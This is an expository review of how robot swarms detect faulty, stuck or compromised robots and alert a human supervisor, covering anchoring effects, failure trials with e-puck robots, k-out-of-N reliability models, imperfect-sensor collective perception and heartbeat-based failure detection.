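# Detecting faulty, stuck or compromised robots in a swarm and alerting the supervisor

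## Robot swarms, their supervisors and the ways a robot can go wrong

A robot swarm is a large group of fairly simple robots that coordinate without a central controller. Each robot reacts to what it senses nearby and to messages from its neighbours, and the group's behaviour arises from these reactions. Engineers propose swarms for work that is dangerous or spread over a wide area, such as clearing mines, searching a disaster site or monitoring farmland. A supervisor, who may be one person or a small team, oversees the whole group and can intervene with individual robots. Robots break down, get stuck and wear out, and attackers can take them over, so software has to work out which robot is in trouble and whether the supervisor needs to know.

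Most researchers take their definition of a robot swarm from the roboticist Erol Şahin's *Swarm Robotics* (2005). Under this definition, the robots are autonomous, numerous and mostly alike, sense and communicate only locally, and would do the task badly or not at all on their own. The required number is loose, and Şahin thought most people would accept 10 to 20 robots as a swarm. His definition allows a radio channel that reaches every robot for loading a program, but not for coordination, because a group that coordinates this way will probably not scale.

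Winfield, Harper and Nembrini's *Towards the Application of Swarm Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems* describes robots that stay together using only short-range radio, without knowing where they or their neighbours are. Each robot regularly broadcasts its own identity and those of its neighbours. When it loses contact with a neighbour, it counts how many of its remaining neighbours are still in contact with the lost one. If that count is at or below a threshold, typically two or three, the robot assumes that it is leaving the group and turns round. Once its number of connections rises again, it picks a new direction at random. These rules keep the robots in one connected radio network. To move the group towards a target object, a robot that senses the object raises its threshold to infinity, so that it turns back whenever it loses a connection. The resulting difference in movement between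 robots that sense the object and those that don't draws the whole swarm towards it. In a simulation, 30 robots surrounded the object.

Small changes to such rules can change the group's behaviour completely. The survey *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) cites a model of animal groups in which each individual moves away from very close neighbours, lines up with those somewhat further off and approaches those further still. The group may swarm loosely, circle in a ring or travel in parallel, depending on the widths of these three zones and the starting positions. This makes supervision awkward, because an observer watching one robot in isolation can tell little about whether it is working properly.

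### What the supervisor sees and can do

A swarm should mostly run itself, but Kolling and colleagues give three reasons for keeping a person involved: a person can correct the automation's shortcomings, may have information that the robots lack, and can tell the robots when the goal changes. The supervisor can switch the swarm from one behaviour to another, change a parameter such as the spacing between robots, place virtual beacons in the environment, or steer a few robots that the others follow. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) lists much the same methods and adds selecting subgroups.

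Nearly all of these commands go to the whole group or part of it, because steering each robot becomes too demanding as the swarm grows (*Fluidic Body*, 2026). Kolling and colleagues describe this in the notation computer scientists use for the time or memory a program needs. If a person looks after *n* independent robots one by one, the effort grows in proportion to *n*, written O(*n*). If the robots coordinate among themselves, the effort can ideally stay constant, written O(1), however many robots join. But if every robot has some chance of needing individual attention, the supervisor's work again grows with the size of the swarm.

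The display often shows a summary as well. In one foraging experiment that the same survey describes, operators who received only the swarm's centre and average heading did about as well as operators who received every robot's position. A summary is therefore useful for steering over a poor radio link, but it makes a broken robot hard to find. In a swarm of 100, one robot that falls behind shifts the centre by only a hundredth of the distance it has lost.

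Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces*, built a tablet display that shows each of 20 simulated robots as they search for a target. Working robots are dark blue, deactivated ones light blue and trapped ones yellow. Messages warn of hazards, and the supervisor can tap a map cell to make the robots avoid it, or swipe near a trapped robot to push it and its neighbours free. The supervisor cannot select a single robot, because the designers found it too hard to hit one among several close together. In nearly half of the 186 five-minute tasks, carried out by 31 participants, the swarm lost six or more of its 20 robots. The study left out sensor noise and physical robot failures, and the simulator supplied each robot's state to the display. In the field, software would have to detect which robots were trapped before the display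 could colour them yellow.

### Faults, failures and anomalies

A fault is a defect in a robot's hardware or software, even if it does not yet affect what the robot does. *Adaptive Online Fault Diagnosis in Autonomous Robot Swarms* (O'Keeffe, Tarapore and colleagues, 2018) covers six faults: a program that hangs and leaves the robot repeating its last action, a loss of power, sensors that fail entirely, sensors that detect only what is ahead, a wheel motor that stops, and a wheel motor that turns at half speed.

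Of these six, only the loss of power is a complete failure, in which the robot stops moving, sensing and signalling. The standard case is a dead battery. The other robots treat the failed robot as an obstacle and drive round it.

A robot with a broken motor and a working radio has partially failed. In Winfield and colleagues' swarm, the robot's neighbours still count it as a member, and because their movement depends on staying in contact, it can hold them back. This effect, called anchoring, makes a partial failure more troublesome for the swarm than a complete one.

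An anomaly is behaviour that differs from what is expected or from what the other robots do, and it doesn't always involve a fault. Kolling and colleagues mention underwater gliders that rise to the surface for a brief satellite connection and then return to the swarm. During this trip, a working glider leaves the group, moves in an odd direction and doesn't respond to nearby robots. A robot's surroundings can also make it look anomalous when it is working properly. In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) simulated robots that estimated what share of a floor was white. When the white tiles lay in clusters, honest robots' estimates varied widely, which raised the risk that the others would mistake them for bad robots.

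A compromised robot is one that an attacker controls or feeds false data. It might, for example, broadcast false positions. A damaged position sensor can produce the same messages, and a neighbouring robot that receives them may be unable to tell the difference. Researchers therefore use a broader term from distributed computing, "Byzantine robot", for any robot that may send wrong or inconsistent information, whether by fault or by intent. The cause still matters for detection, because an attacker can study the detector and keep the errors in the false data small enough to avoid detection.

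### When the place holds the robot

Robots often get stuck because of the ground they are crossing. In *ForEnt*, Kirdwichai and Tarapore (2026) walked a four-legged robot through eight forest sites near Southampton, using the same gait and speed limit throughout. Over about 1.7 km, it became trapped 69 times. It was trapped 12 times in 200 metres at one site, but covered 227 metres at another without a single entrapment. Vines caught its legs, fallen logs tripped it or lifted its feet off the ground, and its feet sank into soft soil. The researchers were deliberately looking for entrapments, so the overall rate is a poor guide to forests in general, but the robot itself is unlikely to explain the difference between sites.

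Their labels also show how much checking it takes to establish that a robot is stuck. A program first marked every period of more than three seconds in which the robot moved at least 0.3 metres per second slower than commanded. A person then watched the video and removed the cases in which the robot had stopped or turned as it should. The remaining events fell into three grades: those that an operator could resolve by remote control, those in which someone had to lift the robot, and those in which the motors shut down or a sensor mount broke. In the third grade, the ground has caused a fault in the robot, and moving it to better ground will no longer fix the problem.

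Some swarms use stuck robots to mark impassable ground. In *Power in Numbers*, Tsunoda, Otsuka and colleagues (2024) sent robots towards a goal one at a time across ground with hidden impassable zones. A robot that runs into a zone stays at its edge, and later robots steer round it at a fixed distance. Each stuck robot therefore covers a stretch of the zone's boundary. The total boundary is finite, so after a finite number of losses the stuck robots mark all of it and the next robot gets through. The proof requires that an open route exists and that the fixed distance is smaller than the gap between that route and the impassable ground; otherwise the stuck robots would close the route. No robot has to determine that it or another is stuck. Alerts for individual stuck robots would report expected behaviour, not faults.

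### Self-detection and peer detection

A robot can look for faults in itself (endogenous detection, or self-detection) or in other robots (exogenous detection, or peer detection). In self-detection, a robot might compare the movement it commanded with the movement it measured, which finds many broken sensors and motors. Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis (2017), in *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms*, point out that self-detection fails when the power supply or the onboard computer breaks, because the part that should detect the fault has stopped too. Tarapore, Lima and colleagues, in *To err is robotic, to tolerate immunological*, add that a robot may correctly detect its fault but be unable to tell the other robots or a human operator, because the same fault has disabled its communication. The problem is worse with a compromised robot, because its reports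 on its own health cannot be trusted.

Peer detection needs no cooperation from the faulty robot, but neighbours see only outward behaviour. O'Keeffe and colleagues give the example of two robots standing motionless beside a wall. One drove into the wall after losing its sensors, and the other happened to be there when its motors failed. They look the same from outside. Many methods also treat whatever most robots do as normal. O'Keeffe (2024) notes in *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms with an Artificial Antibody* that such methods cannot easily detect a fault that affects the majority. If dust slows every robot, for example, they treat the slower speed as normal. O'Keeffe and colleagues concluded in 2018 that a swarm needs both kinds of detection, with each robot's estimate of its own behaviour checked against what its neighbours observe. That seems right, though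 a silent robot could still be dead, have a dead radio, or be working out of range.

### Three decisions

Alerting the supervisor to a defect in one robot requires deciding whether the robot is abnormal, whether the abnormality matters to the group, and whether to tell the supervisor now.

To judge whether a robot is abnormal, software needs a description of normal behaviour, taken from a model or from the other robots. How much a fault matters depends on how the robot fails and on how many robots the task can spare. O'Keeffe and colleagues observe that a task which needs *n* working robots is safer with *n*+1 than with exactly *n*, so a dead battery can matter more once the spare robots are gone. Whether to tell a person depends on what that person could do about the fault and how much harm a delay would do. A remote supervisor may be able to back a robot out of tangled vines, but someone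 on site has to lift one that has fallen over.

Engineers usually divide the work into detection, diagnosis and recovery. Diagnosis identifies the broken part, which helps with the repair but doesn't establish whether the fault harms the group or whether the supervisor should be interrupted. For the same reason, it helps to distinguish detections from alerts, though many studies call both "alarms". A detection is the software's judgement that a robot is faulty or anomalous, and an alert is what the system shows the supervisor as a result. A system can make hundreds of detections and show only a few alerts.

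Detection software can make two kinds of error: a false alarm, when it reports a healthy robot as faulty, and a miss, when it fails to report a faulty one. *Bugs with Features* (2025) describes a false alarm in a swarm whose robots alternate between moving and pausing, and look for neighbours that stay put. Two healthy robots that pause at the same moment may mistake each other for stuck robots. The robots then avoid the supposed failures, and the swarm can break into several groups that head in different directions, even if no supervisor sees the false alarm.

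Designers can trade false alarms against missed faults. A detector that waits for more evidence will raise fewer false alarms but find real faults later, possibly too late to be of use. Whether an alarm is false also depends on what the detector is meant to find. If a working robot is trapped in mud, an alarm is false for a fault detector but correct for a detector of stuck robots, and the supervisor may well want to know in either case. Error rates from two studies are comparable only if both use the same definition of a faulty robot.

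### The claim that spare robots are enough

This effort would be largely unnecessary if swarms could absorb the loss of single robots, as many of their proponents say they can. In Şahin's account, which takes ants as the model, a swarm keeps working when individual robots fail, though at lower performance. Şahin gives four reasons: other robots can make up for any that is lost, which makes each one dispensable; there is no central part whose destruction would stop the rest; simple robots break less often; and many sensors together give a better signal than one.

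Winfield and colleagues wrote that fault tolerance in a swarm "comes for free", without special effort by the designer. They also noted that researchers used "robust" in at least five senses, including tolerance of robots that drop out and tolerance of robots that fail in a way that works against the group. Having spare robots supports only the claim that a swarm tolerates dropouts, which is much weaker than the claim that it tolerates harmful failures. Spares do not obviously help in their own example, anchoring.

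Researchers still describe swarms as robust. IRIDIA, the swarm robotics laboratory at the Université Libre de Bruxelles, attributes this robustness to high redundancy and the absence of leaders or fixed roles. Hunt and Hauert (2020), in *A checklist for safe robot swarms*, count robustness among the main benefits of swarms, but ask engineers to answer ten safety questions before deploying one. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) reports that the remaining robots take over search and relay roles after others fail, but presents this as the result of representative tests, not a worst-case guarantee. O'Keeffe recounts other studies which found that single failures can disrupt a whole swarm.

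If the claim holds, a supervisor can ignore any one robot and need only watch how many are left. The claim is best treated as an assumption, and researchers have tested it by breaking robots on purpose and by modelling how reliability changes with swarm size. They have also measured how well software picks out faulty, worn or compromised robots. To study the human side, they have tested whether people notice a degraded swarm, calculated alert load and run trials with operators who receive alerts. Field exercises, drone shows and accidents show what happens outside the laboratory.

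## Trials and reliability models of swarms with broken robots

In *Safety in Numbers*, Winfield and Nembrini (2005) examined whether a swarm only needs enough spare robots to tolerate faults, or whether it also matters which part of a robot breaks. They studied the radio-linked swarm whose robots turn back when they lose contact with their neighbours. They used failure mode and effects analysis, in which an engineer lists the possible faults and works out how each would affect the whole system.

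Winfield and Nembrini list six faults: broken motors, a dead radio, broken obstacle sensors, a broken beacon sensor, a failure of the control software, and the loss of all systems at once. They checked each fault against five swarm tasks: staying together, maintaining the radio network, moving towards a beacon, avoiding obstacles and surrounding the beacon. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect on the swarm and nine had a minor one. A robot with a dead radio, for example, wanders off and becomes a moving obstacle. The other six had serious effects, all due to anchoring. Three of these involve broken motors, and three involve a software failure that leaves the robot standing still or turning on the spot, which Winfield and Nembrini thought unlikely but included to be cautious. The loss of all systems was the least serious fault for the swarm, although it is the worst for the robot itself.

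The count of six in 30 does not account for how likely each fault is, so it does not mean a one-in-five risk. Winfield and Nembrini expected the motor drive to be a robot's least reliable part. They considered faults in only a small number of robots, which they conservatively put at under 5% of the swarm, or one robot in a swarm of 30. Because they reasoned mainly from the rules the robots follow, they could not say how long one immobile robot would hold the others back, though simulations suggested that the swarm sometimes pulls free.

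### Ten robots and a beacon

In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield deliberately made robots fail to measure the effect. Ten e-pucks, small two-wheeled robots designed for teaching, had to cross an arena together towards an infrared beacon.

These robots use infrared light instead of radio to stay together. Each one flashes 80 times a second, so the others can tell it apart from background infrared. A robot turns away from anything that comes too close. If it goes 2.5 seconds without doing so, it turns towards the middle of the group, which it estimates from the flashes around it.

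Each robot's beacon sensor detects only whether the beacon's light reaches the robot, not the direction it comes from. The robots in front shade those behind. A lit robot keeps slightly more distance from its neighbours than a shaded one, and this difference makes the group drift towards the beacon at about 12 cm a minute. The drift comes from the interaction between robots and needs at least five of them.

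Bjerknes and Winfield then disabled one or two robots during a run and measured how long the others took to get away from them. They call this the self-repair time, but "escape time" describes it better because the failed robots stay disabled. The baseline is the time the group would need to leave a failed robot behind if that robot did not slow it down. They ran each case ten times.

| Failed robots | Mean escape time | Standard deviation |
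|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no slowing | 328 s | 174 s |
| One complete failure | 387 s | 132 s |
| Two complete failures | 453 s | 172 s |
| One partial failure (motors only) | 879 s | 417 s |
| Two partial failures (motors only) | 1279 s | none given; 6 of 10 runs reached the beacon |

One dead robot added 59 seconds to the baseline, but the runs varied so much that this difference has a standard error of about 69 seconds. Ten runs therefore cannot show that a single dead robot slows the group. One robot with broken motors added 551 seconds, with a standard error of about 143, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain that delay.

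With two partial failures, the swarm performed worse than its mean escape time suggests, because the mean excludes the four runs in which the group failed to escape. Even in the six successful runs, as many as three healthy robots stayed behind with the two broken ones. This left as few as five robots in the group, the smallest number that still drifts towards the beacon.

Bjerknes and Winfield also looked at robots with failed infrared sensors. Such a robot may get lost, and it slowed the group, but in their trials the whole swarm still reached the beacon.

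### How one robot holds back the rest

When a robot's motors fail, its infrared emitter keeps flashing, and its neighbours respond to it as they would to a working robot. A neighbour that has gone 2.5 seconds without avoiding anything turns towards the flashing around it, including the broken robot's. Working robots attract each other this way, so they all shift a little and the group moves on, but the broken robot cannot move, so the others have to close the gap and those nearest to it keep coming back. They flash too, so robots further ahead turn back towards them, and the delay spreads through the group.

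Meanwhile, the difference in spacing between lit and shaded robots still pushes the group towards the beacon. The group escapes once this drift outweighs the attraction to the broken robot. In one recorded run, the motors of a robot at the front failed at about 450 seconds, and the last robot to escape did so at about 1150 seconds. One healthy robot kept circling near the broken one, which was the only robot left to attract it after the rest of the group had gone.

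A dead robot does not flash, so it does not draw the others back. In the corresponding run with a complete failure, the group left the robot behind after about 330 seconds, close to the baseline. A supervisor should therefore attend to a faulty robot that still transmits before one that has stopped transmitting.

### How long enough robots keep working

A reliability model uses the reliability of a system's parts to calculate the chance that the system still works after a given time. The simplest model of a swarm treats every robot as a spare for every other. If each of *N* robots has failed with probability *p*, and failures are independent, the chance that at least one still works is 1 − *pᴺ*. With ten robots and *p* = 0.5, that is 0.999. But this model counts the swarm as working even if only one e-puck survives, and one e-puck cannot find the beacon alone.

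Bjerknes and Winfield therefore used a k-out-of-N model, in which the swarm works as long as at least *k* of its *N* robots do. Let *r* be the chance that one robot is still working at time *t*. If robots fail at a constant rate, then

*r* = e^(−*t*/MTBF).

The chance that a particular set of *i* robots works while the others have failed is *rⁱ*(1 − *r*)^(*N*−*i*). There are C(*N*, *i*) ways to choose that set, where C(*N*, *i*) is the number of combinations of *i* robots out of *N*. Adding up every case with enough working robots gives the reliability of the swarm:

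*R* = sum, from *i* = *k* to *N*, of C(*N*, *i*) · *rⁱ* · (1 − *r*)^(*N*−*i*).

For the e-pucks, *k* is 5 and *N* is 10. Bjerknes and Winfield assumed an MTBF of 480 minutes. After 100 minutes, *r* is e^(−0.208), or 0.81, so about eight robots are still working on average, and the swarm's reliability is 0.995. Reliability falls to 0.92 after 200 minutes. After 300 minutes, *r* is 0.54, an average of 5.4 robots are working, and reliability is 0.71. Bjerknes and Winfield write at one point that the swarm becomes unreliable after about 100 minutes, but by their own formula, reliability is only starting to decline then. At the measured speed, the swarm would travel about 12 metres in 100 minutes.

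The MTBF of eight hours comes from a study by Carlson and Murphy, who followed 13 robots from three manufacturers for two years. The study does not show how often e-pucks fail. Bjerknes and Winfield suspected that theirs failed more often, because of the design of the battery connector, but had no systematic data. The formula also assumes, optimistically, that robots fail independently. Batteries charged together tend to run flat at about the same time, and a group that loses several robots at once uses up its spares much sooner than the formula predicts.

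More seriously, the formula treats a failed robot as if it had vanished, whereas in the trials a robot with broken motors stayed in place and held back the others.

### Why a larger swarm can be less reliable

Winfield and Nembrini had tried to account for this in their earlier paper. They gave each robot a probability *p*₁ of motor failure and *p*₆ of complete failure, and suggested

*R* = (1 − *p*₁)*ᴺ* − *p*₆*ᴺ*.

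The first term is the chance that no robot has broken motors, and the second is the chance that all the robots have failed completely. Each added robot is a spare in case others fail completely, but it might also anchor the group if its own motors break. With *p*₆ = 0.1 and *p*₁ = 0.001, the best size is between three and four robots. Winfield and Nembrini attached "a clear health warning" to this result, which is justified because the formula treats the whole swarm as failed as soon as one motor drive fails. In the later trials, ten robots always escaped from a single immobile one.

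Bjerknes and Winfield kept the k-out-of-N formula but asked instead whether the swarm can escape faster than its robots fail. A robot can fail anywhere in the group, so on average the others must travel half the group's diameter to leave it behind. The diameter of a roughly circular group grows in proportion to √*N*, while this swarm's speed falls in proportion to 1/√*N*. Escape time is distance divided by speed, so it is proportional to *N*. The trial with ten robots and one partial failure took 879 seconds, so the escape time is 87.9*N* seconds. For 40 robots, that is 3516 seconds, or nearly an hour.

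They also replaced the fixed minimum of five working robots with *k* = 0.9*N*, meaning that the swarm can cope as long as no more than a tenth of its robots have failed. They chose this value because the group always escaped when one robot in ten had broken motors, but broke down in four of ten runs when two in ten did.

For 40 robots, *k* is 36, so the reliability is the probability that no more than four fail during one escape. With an MTBF of 28,800 seconds, each robot survives the 3516 seconds with probability 0.885. On average 4.6 robots fail in that time, slightly more than the four that the swarm can lose, and the formula gives a reliability of 0.51. The same calculation gives 0.97 for ten robots, 0.89 for 20 and practically zero for 100.

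Adding spares does not help because the number of failures grows faster than the number of spares. If the swarm doubles in size, it can tolerate twice as many failures, but about four times as many robots fail during each escape, because twice as many robots can fail and the escape takes twice as long. With these figures, the expected share of failed robots passes one tenth when the swarm reaches about 35 robots. A swarm of 40 loses one robot every 12 minutes on average and takes 59 minutes to get away from a failed one.

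A swarm can be larger if its robots are more reliable. According to the paper, the largest swarm that still has a reliability of 0.9 grows from 20 robots to 70 when the MTBF rises from 8 to 24 hours. The paper describes this increase in MTBF as four-fold, but it is three-fold.

The model's simplifications bias the figure of 0.5 for 40 robots in both directions, so it should not be read as a forecast. The model is too pessimistic in assuming that every failure is a motor failure with the emitter still running, because the eight-hour MTBF covers failures of all kinds, many of which would not anchor the swarm. It is too optimistic in using the escape time from one broken robot even when up to four have failed, because a second broken robot lengthened the escape considerably in the trials. It also covers only a single escape, and a long mission may need many. Both constants come from groups of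 ten, and Bjerknes and Winfield concede that the one-tenth limit may not hold for larger swarms. They are more confident that this swarm will eventually stop working as it grows, and at a smaller size than one would expect. Their argument is sound as long as escape time grows with swarm size, which a hardware trial with 30 or 40 robots could check.

### When the swarm can spare a robot

Bjerknes and Winfield distinguish parallel work from team work. In parallel work, such as collecting litter from a field, any one robot could complete the task alone, and more robots only speed it up. Team work needs several robots to interact, as the e-pucks must do to move towards the beacon.

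A supervisor can use this distinction as a first test of whether a lost robot matters. If 40 robots work in parallel and one drops out, the work slows by about a fortieth, provided that the robots were not getting in each other's way. The supervisor can leave the robot until someone has time to fetch it. In team work, the loss may have no visible effect until fewer than *k* robots are working, when the task stops. The supervisor therefore needs to know how many more robots the group can lose.

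That margin is hard to find. Winfield and Nembrini wrote earlier that it was by no means clear how to determine *k*, and Bjerknes and Winfield obtained it by experiment. Field tests and simulations cover only the cases someone has tried. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a survey, describes an alternative by Kouvaros and Lomuscio. They insert faults into a mathematical model of a swarm and use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, to find the ratio of faulty to working robots at which the swarm still functions. They applied this method to the alpha algorithm, an earlier relative of the e-pucks' rules that relies on radio contact. The result holds for the model, so its accuracy for real robots depends on how well the model represents their failures.

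Losing a robot's work affects a group differently depending on whether the robots work in parallel or as a team. A broken robot that stays in the group can also do harm, sometimes more than the loss of its work does, as happened with the e-pucks. With one robot's motors broken, nine still worked, far more than the five needed, yet the group took more than twice as long as the baseline to get away.

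*Swarm Performance Indicators* (2023) proposes a way to separate the two effects. In its worked example, a researcher simulates 25 robots, one of them faulty, and then only the 24 healthy ones. If the 24 do better, the faulty robot is harming the swarm's performance. An engineer could run this comparison for each likely fault before deployment and use the results to set the alerts. A fault that reduces only the robot's own work can go into a log, but if it makes the other robots perform worse, someone needs to switch the robot off or remove it.

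Failed robots can still harm a swarm whose members work in parallel, because they share the same ground. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) found that motor failures had little or no effect on other robots in open space, but a clearer effect where a stuck robot could block a corridor or where the robots had to maintain links to a fixed point. Failures can also spread through wear. Winfield and Nembrini point out that when robots sort or carry objects, each failure may leave more work for the rest, making them more likely to fail too.

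A supervisor can therefore safely ignore a lost robot if the others can do the task without it and its signals and position no longer affect them. A dead e-puck in an open arena meets both conditions as long as at least five others are working, but an e-puck with broken motors does not meet the second condition from the start.

### Whether other swarms behave the same way

All the trials used one algorithm on one set of ten robots, and Bjerknes and Winfield anticipated the objection that their results might not generalize. They expected the k-out-of-N model to apply to any teamwork, and the argument about escape times to apply to any swarm in which failures can happen faster than escapes. They added that even if the second expectation was wrong, a single counterexample is enough to cast doubt on a general claim, as the philosopher Karl Popper argued about scientific theories.

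The reply refutes the assumption that swarms are robust by default. It is less useful to a supervisor with a different swarm, because one counterexample does not show how common the problem is. The mechanism does generalise, so anchoring should occur wherever robots move to stay near their neighbours and keep responding to a neighbour that has stopped. There is no reason to expect it if either condition is missing.

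Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka also found anchoring in their simulations for *Bugs with Features*. Their swarms had 25 to 60 small robots that detected one another with cameras and tried to keep a preferred distance by moving towards neighbours that were too far away and away from those that were too close. When 10% or 20% of the robots were fixed in place, the healthy ones clustered around them. The same percentage of failures seemed to affect larger swarms more. In a swarm of 40 with eight stuck robots, the healthy ones never settled on a common direction. These robots used different sensing and movement rules from the e-pucks, so anchoring is not specific to one algorithm.

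Swarms with a different organisation may do much better. In *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024), robots form a network in which one acts as the "brain", and another can replace it if it fails. The remaining robots reorganised themselves in every trial with up to two-thirds of the swarm permanently out of action, including in simulations that started with 65 robots. But the experimenters made robots fail by shutting them down, which the e-pucks also tolerated well. A robot that stayed in the network with broken motors would be a harder test.

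### Robots that discount a stopped neighbour

Since anchoring depends on how healthy robots respond to broken ones, changing that response may remove it without any repair. *Bugs with Features* tests this idea in simulation. A moving robot with only a camera has trouble telling whether a neighbour is moving, because its own motion also shifts the image. The robots therefore pause for about 0.6 seconds after every one to two seconds of movement, a pattern borrowed from young locusts. During a pause, a robot marks any neighbour that stays motionless for as long as it is visible. Once it moves again, it still steers away from a marked neighbour that is too close, to prevent collisions, but it no longer moves towards one that is far away, which is the attraction that causes anchoring.

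Many of the marks are wrong because robots' pauses coincide. In a swarm of 40 healthy robots, each robot wrongly marked between one and two neighbours per cycle on average, or 10% to 20% of those around it. The researchers tried halving the strength of the response to marked neighbours, but this did not limit the damage from these errors. They succeeded by having each robot, at each time step, treat a marked neighbour as faulty with probability one half and as healthy otherwise. Healthy robots then remain attracted to one another enough to stay together, while the attraction to a stuck robot becomes weak enough for the others to leave it.

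With eight of 40 robots stuck, this rule kept the healthy ones nearly as well aligned as a hypothetical version in which every robot knew which neighbours were faulty. Because some robots are always pausing, the rule slows a swarm that has no faults. However, the swarm keeps its speed as failures accumulate, whereas an ordinary swarm slows sharply. The method also helped when the faulty robots still moved at 30% of normal speed, after the researchers had tuned the detection thresholds for that case.

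With pauses of 0.6 to 0.7 seconds, lengthening the moving phases from 1.1–2 seconds to 2–3.5 seconds cut false detections from 1.7 to 1.1 per robot, but alignment also fell, from 0.85 to 0.78 on a scale where 1 means that all robots face the same way. A detector that only guides how robots treat their neighbours can tolerate many more errors than one that alerts a person, because each error has a small and brief effect. If the swarm sent the same detections to the supervisor as alerts, 40 healthy robots would produce dozens of false alerts every few seconds.

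These results all come from simulation, with assumptions that favour the method. The robots always recognise one another when visible, and their cameras measure angles without error. In a real swarm, shaking or a poor image could make a stuck robot appear to move. If the method works on hardware, the supervisor will have less reason to hurry to an immobile robot, but someone will still have to count it as unavailable for the task.

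### Swarms in which every sensor is poor

In the trials with e-pucks, two faulty robots out of ten could stop the group. By contrast, in a series of studies by Khai Yi Chin, Carlo Pinciroli and a colleague, every robot had a faulty sensor and the swarm still correctly estimated what share of a floor was covered in black tiles. The task is a stand-in for jobs such as measuring how much of a coral reef has bleached.

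Chin, Khaluf and Pinciroli (2022), in *Minimalistic Collective Perception with Imperfect Sensors*, gave each simulated robot a sensor that reports the correct colour with probability *b*. If the true share of black tiles is *f*, the robot sees black with probability *bf* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*). A robot that knows *b* can work backwards from *s*, the share of its readings that were black:

estimated share = (*s* + *b* − 1) / (2*b* − 1).

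Suppose 75% of the tiles are black and the sensor is right 67.5% of the time. The robot will see black in about 58.75% of its readings, and the formula turns this back into 75%. The robots then exchange estimates with their neighbours and average them, giving more weight to those with higher statistical confidence.

The tests used fixed networks of up to 100 robots and groups of 25 moving ones. A robot decided correctly if it picked which of ten equal ranges contained the true share. With sensors that were right at least 67.5% of the time, every robot eventually did so, within about 17 minutes at ten readings a second. In these tests, a sensor that was wrong in almost a third of its readings only delayed the answer. Most detectors would classify such a sensor as clearly faulty, but a supervisor alerted to each one would have nothing useful to do.

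The result depends on each robot having the correct value for its sensor's accuracy. *Adaptive Self-Calibration for Minimalistic Collective Perception by Imperfect Robot Swarms* (Chin and Pinciroli, 2024) examines what happens when that value is wrong. On a floor that is 95% black, a robot whose sensor is right only 55% of the time sees black in 54.5% of its readings. If its software assumes an accuracy of 95%, it will estimate that 55% of the floor is black. It will also be far too confident in this estimate, so its neighbours will give it extra weight. Much as in anchoring, the damage comes from a defective robot that the others continue to treat as sound.

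In Chin and Pinciroli's remedy, each robot compares its estimate with the average of its neighbours' and recalibrates if the two differ too much. In simulations with 20 robots, this largely prevented the loss of performance when a minority were miscalibrated. It could still help when half were, although correctly calibrated robots sometimes adopted their neighbours' error. It didn't help when every robot was miscalibrated in the same way, because their estimates all agreed. In trials with eight real robots, the remedy neither improved nor worsened performance. Chin and Pinciroli attribute this to short runs, in which the robots made only a twentieth as many observations as in the simulations.

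Sensors also get worse during a task, for example as a lens becomes dirty or the light fades. In *BayesCPF* (Chin and Pinciroli, 2025), every robot loses accuracy over time and estimates both its own sensor's accuracy and the share of black tiles. In simulations with 15 robots, the estimates were close to those of robots that knew their true accuracy, as long as the initial calibration was right. An error in the assumed rate of decline mattered less than an error in the initial calibration. The method failed once accuracy reached 0.5, because the readings are then pure chance (2*b* − 1 in the formula is zero) and no exchange between neighbours can recover the information.

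A supervisor therefore needs to intervene before the sensors' accuracy falls to 0.5, but tests with six real robots suggest that the robots' own estimates may not give a reliable warning. Software degraded their sensor readings until they were correct 70% of the time, then held them at that level, so the sensors remained useful. In every experiment, however, the robots' estimates of their own accuracy eventually fell to 0.5, partly because the floor was almost evenly black and white, which makes accuracy hard to judge. An alert set to go off at 0.5 would have wrongly reported every sensor in the swarm as useless.

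## Tests of detection by missing signals and by comparison with other robots

A robot that has lost all power cannot report its failure, but its neighbours can notice that it has gone quiet. Engineers therefore often have every robot send a regular signal, called a heartbeat, and treat a robot as failed when its signal stops. In *From Fireflies to Fault-Tolerant Swarms of Robots*, Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo (2009) used light as the signal on s-bots, tracked robots about 12 cm across with a ring of coloured lights, a gripper and an all-round camera.

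Some species of firefly flash in unison without a leader. In the usual model, each insect has an internal counter that climbs steadily, sets off a flash at the top and starts again from zero. Seeing another flash pushes the counter up a little, so late insects catch up and the group gradually synchronises. The s-bots work on the same principle. Once they are flashing together, a robot that flashes and sees a neighbour stay dark treats that neighbour as failed.

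In the experiments, a working robot that detected a dark neighbour drove over and gripped it to simulate a repair. The failed robot resumed work 15 seconds later. Christensen reports in *Fault Detection in Autonomous Robots* that the robots detected failures correctly and in good time, both on hardware and in simulation. With the simulated repairs, a swarm survived fairly high failure rates.

These results cover only complete failures, as Millard points out in a doctoral thesis on fault detection in swarms. A robot with broken motors can hold a group in place, but it keeps flashing in time with the others, so they don't detect it. Damaged obstacle sensors don't stop the flashes either, and a program that hangs stops them only if it also controls the lights.

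Christensen's remedy is to add self-detection, so that a robot that finds a fault in itself deliberately stops flashing. In a swarm like the e-pucks, where the flashes also draw neighbours back, this should end the anchoring too. It helps only with faults that a robot can find in itself. The method can also raise false alarms, because the robots treat every missing flash as a fault. An s-bot's camera detects another robot's lights at up to 50 cm, depending on the lighting, so a working robot could appear faulty on a bright day or behind an obstacle.

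### What a group can know about a crash

Clemente and Feletti (2025), in *Fault Detection and Identification by Autonomous Mobile Robots*, worked out mathematically when a group of robots can be certain that one of its members has crashed. Their example is a swarm of firefighting robots that stand still until a fire breaks out, so nobody can tell a working robot from a crashed one by watching it. Contact with the outside world uses a lot of energy, so the robots should call for human maintenance only when one of them has failed.

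In the model, robots are points on a plane. They have no names or numbers. Each robot sees all the others and has a light with a few possible colours. A crashed robot stays where it is and shows its last colour forever.

If all the robots act at the same moment in every round, they can detect a crash by switching their lights between colour 0 and colour 1 each time. If one crashes while showing 1, the others still switch to 0. In the next round, every working robot sees a colour that differs from its own, so it changes its light to an alarm colour and stops moving. Detection takes one round, never produces a false alarm and works even if only one robot survives.

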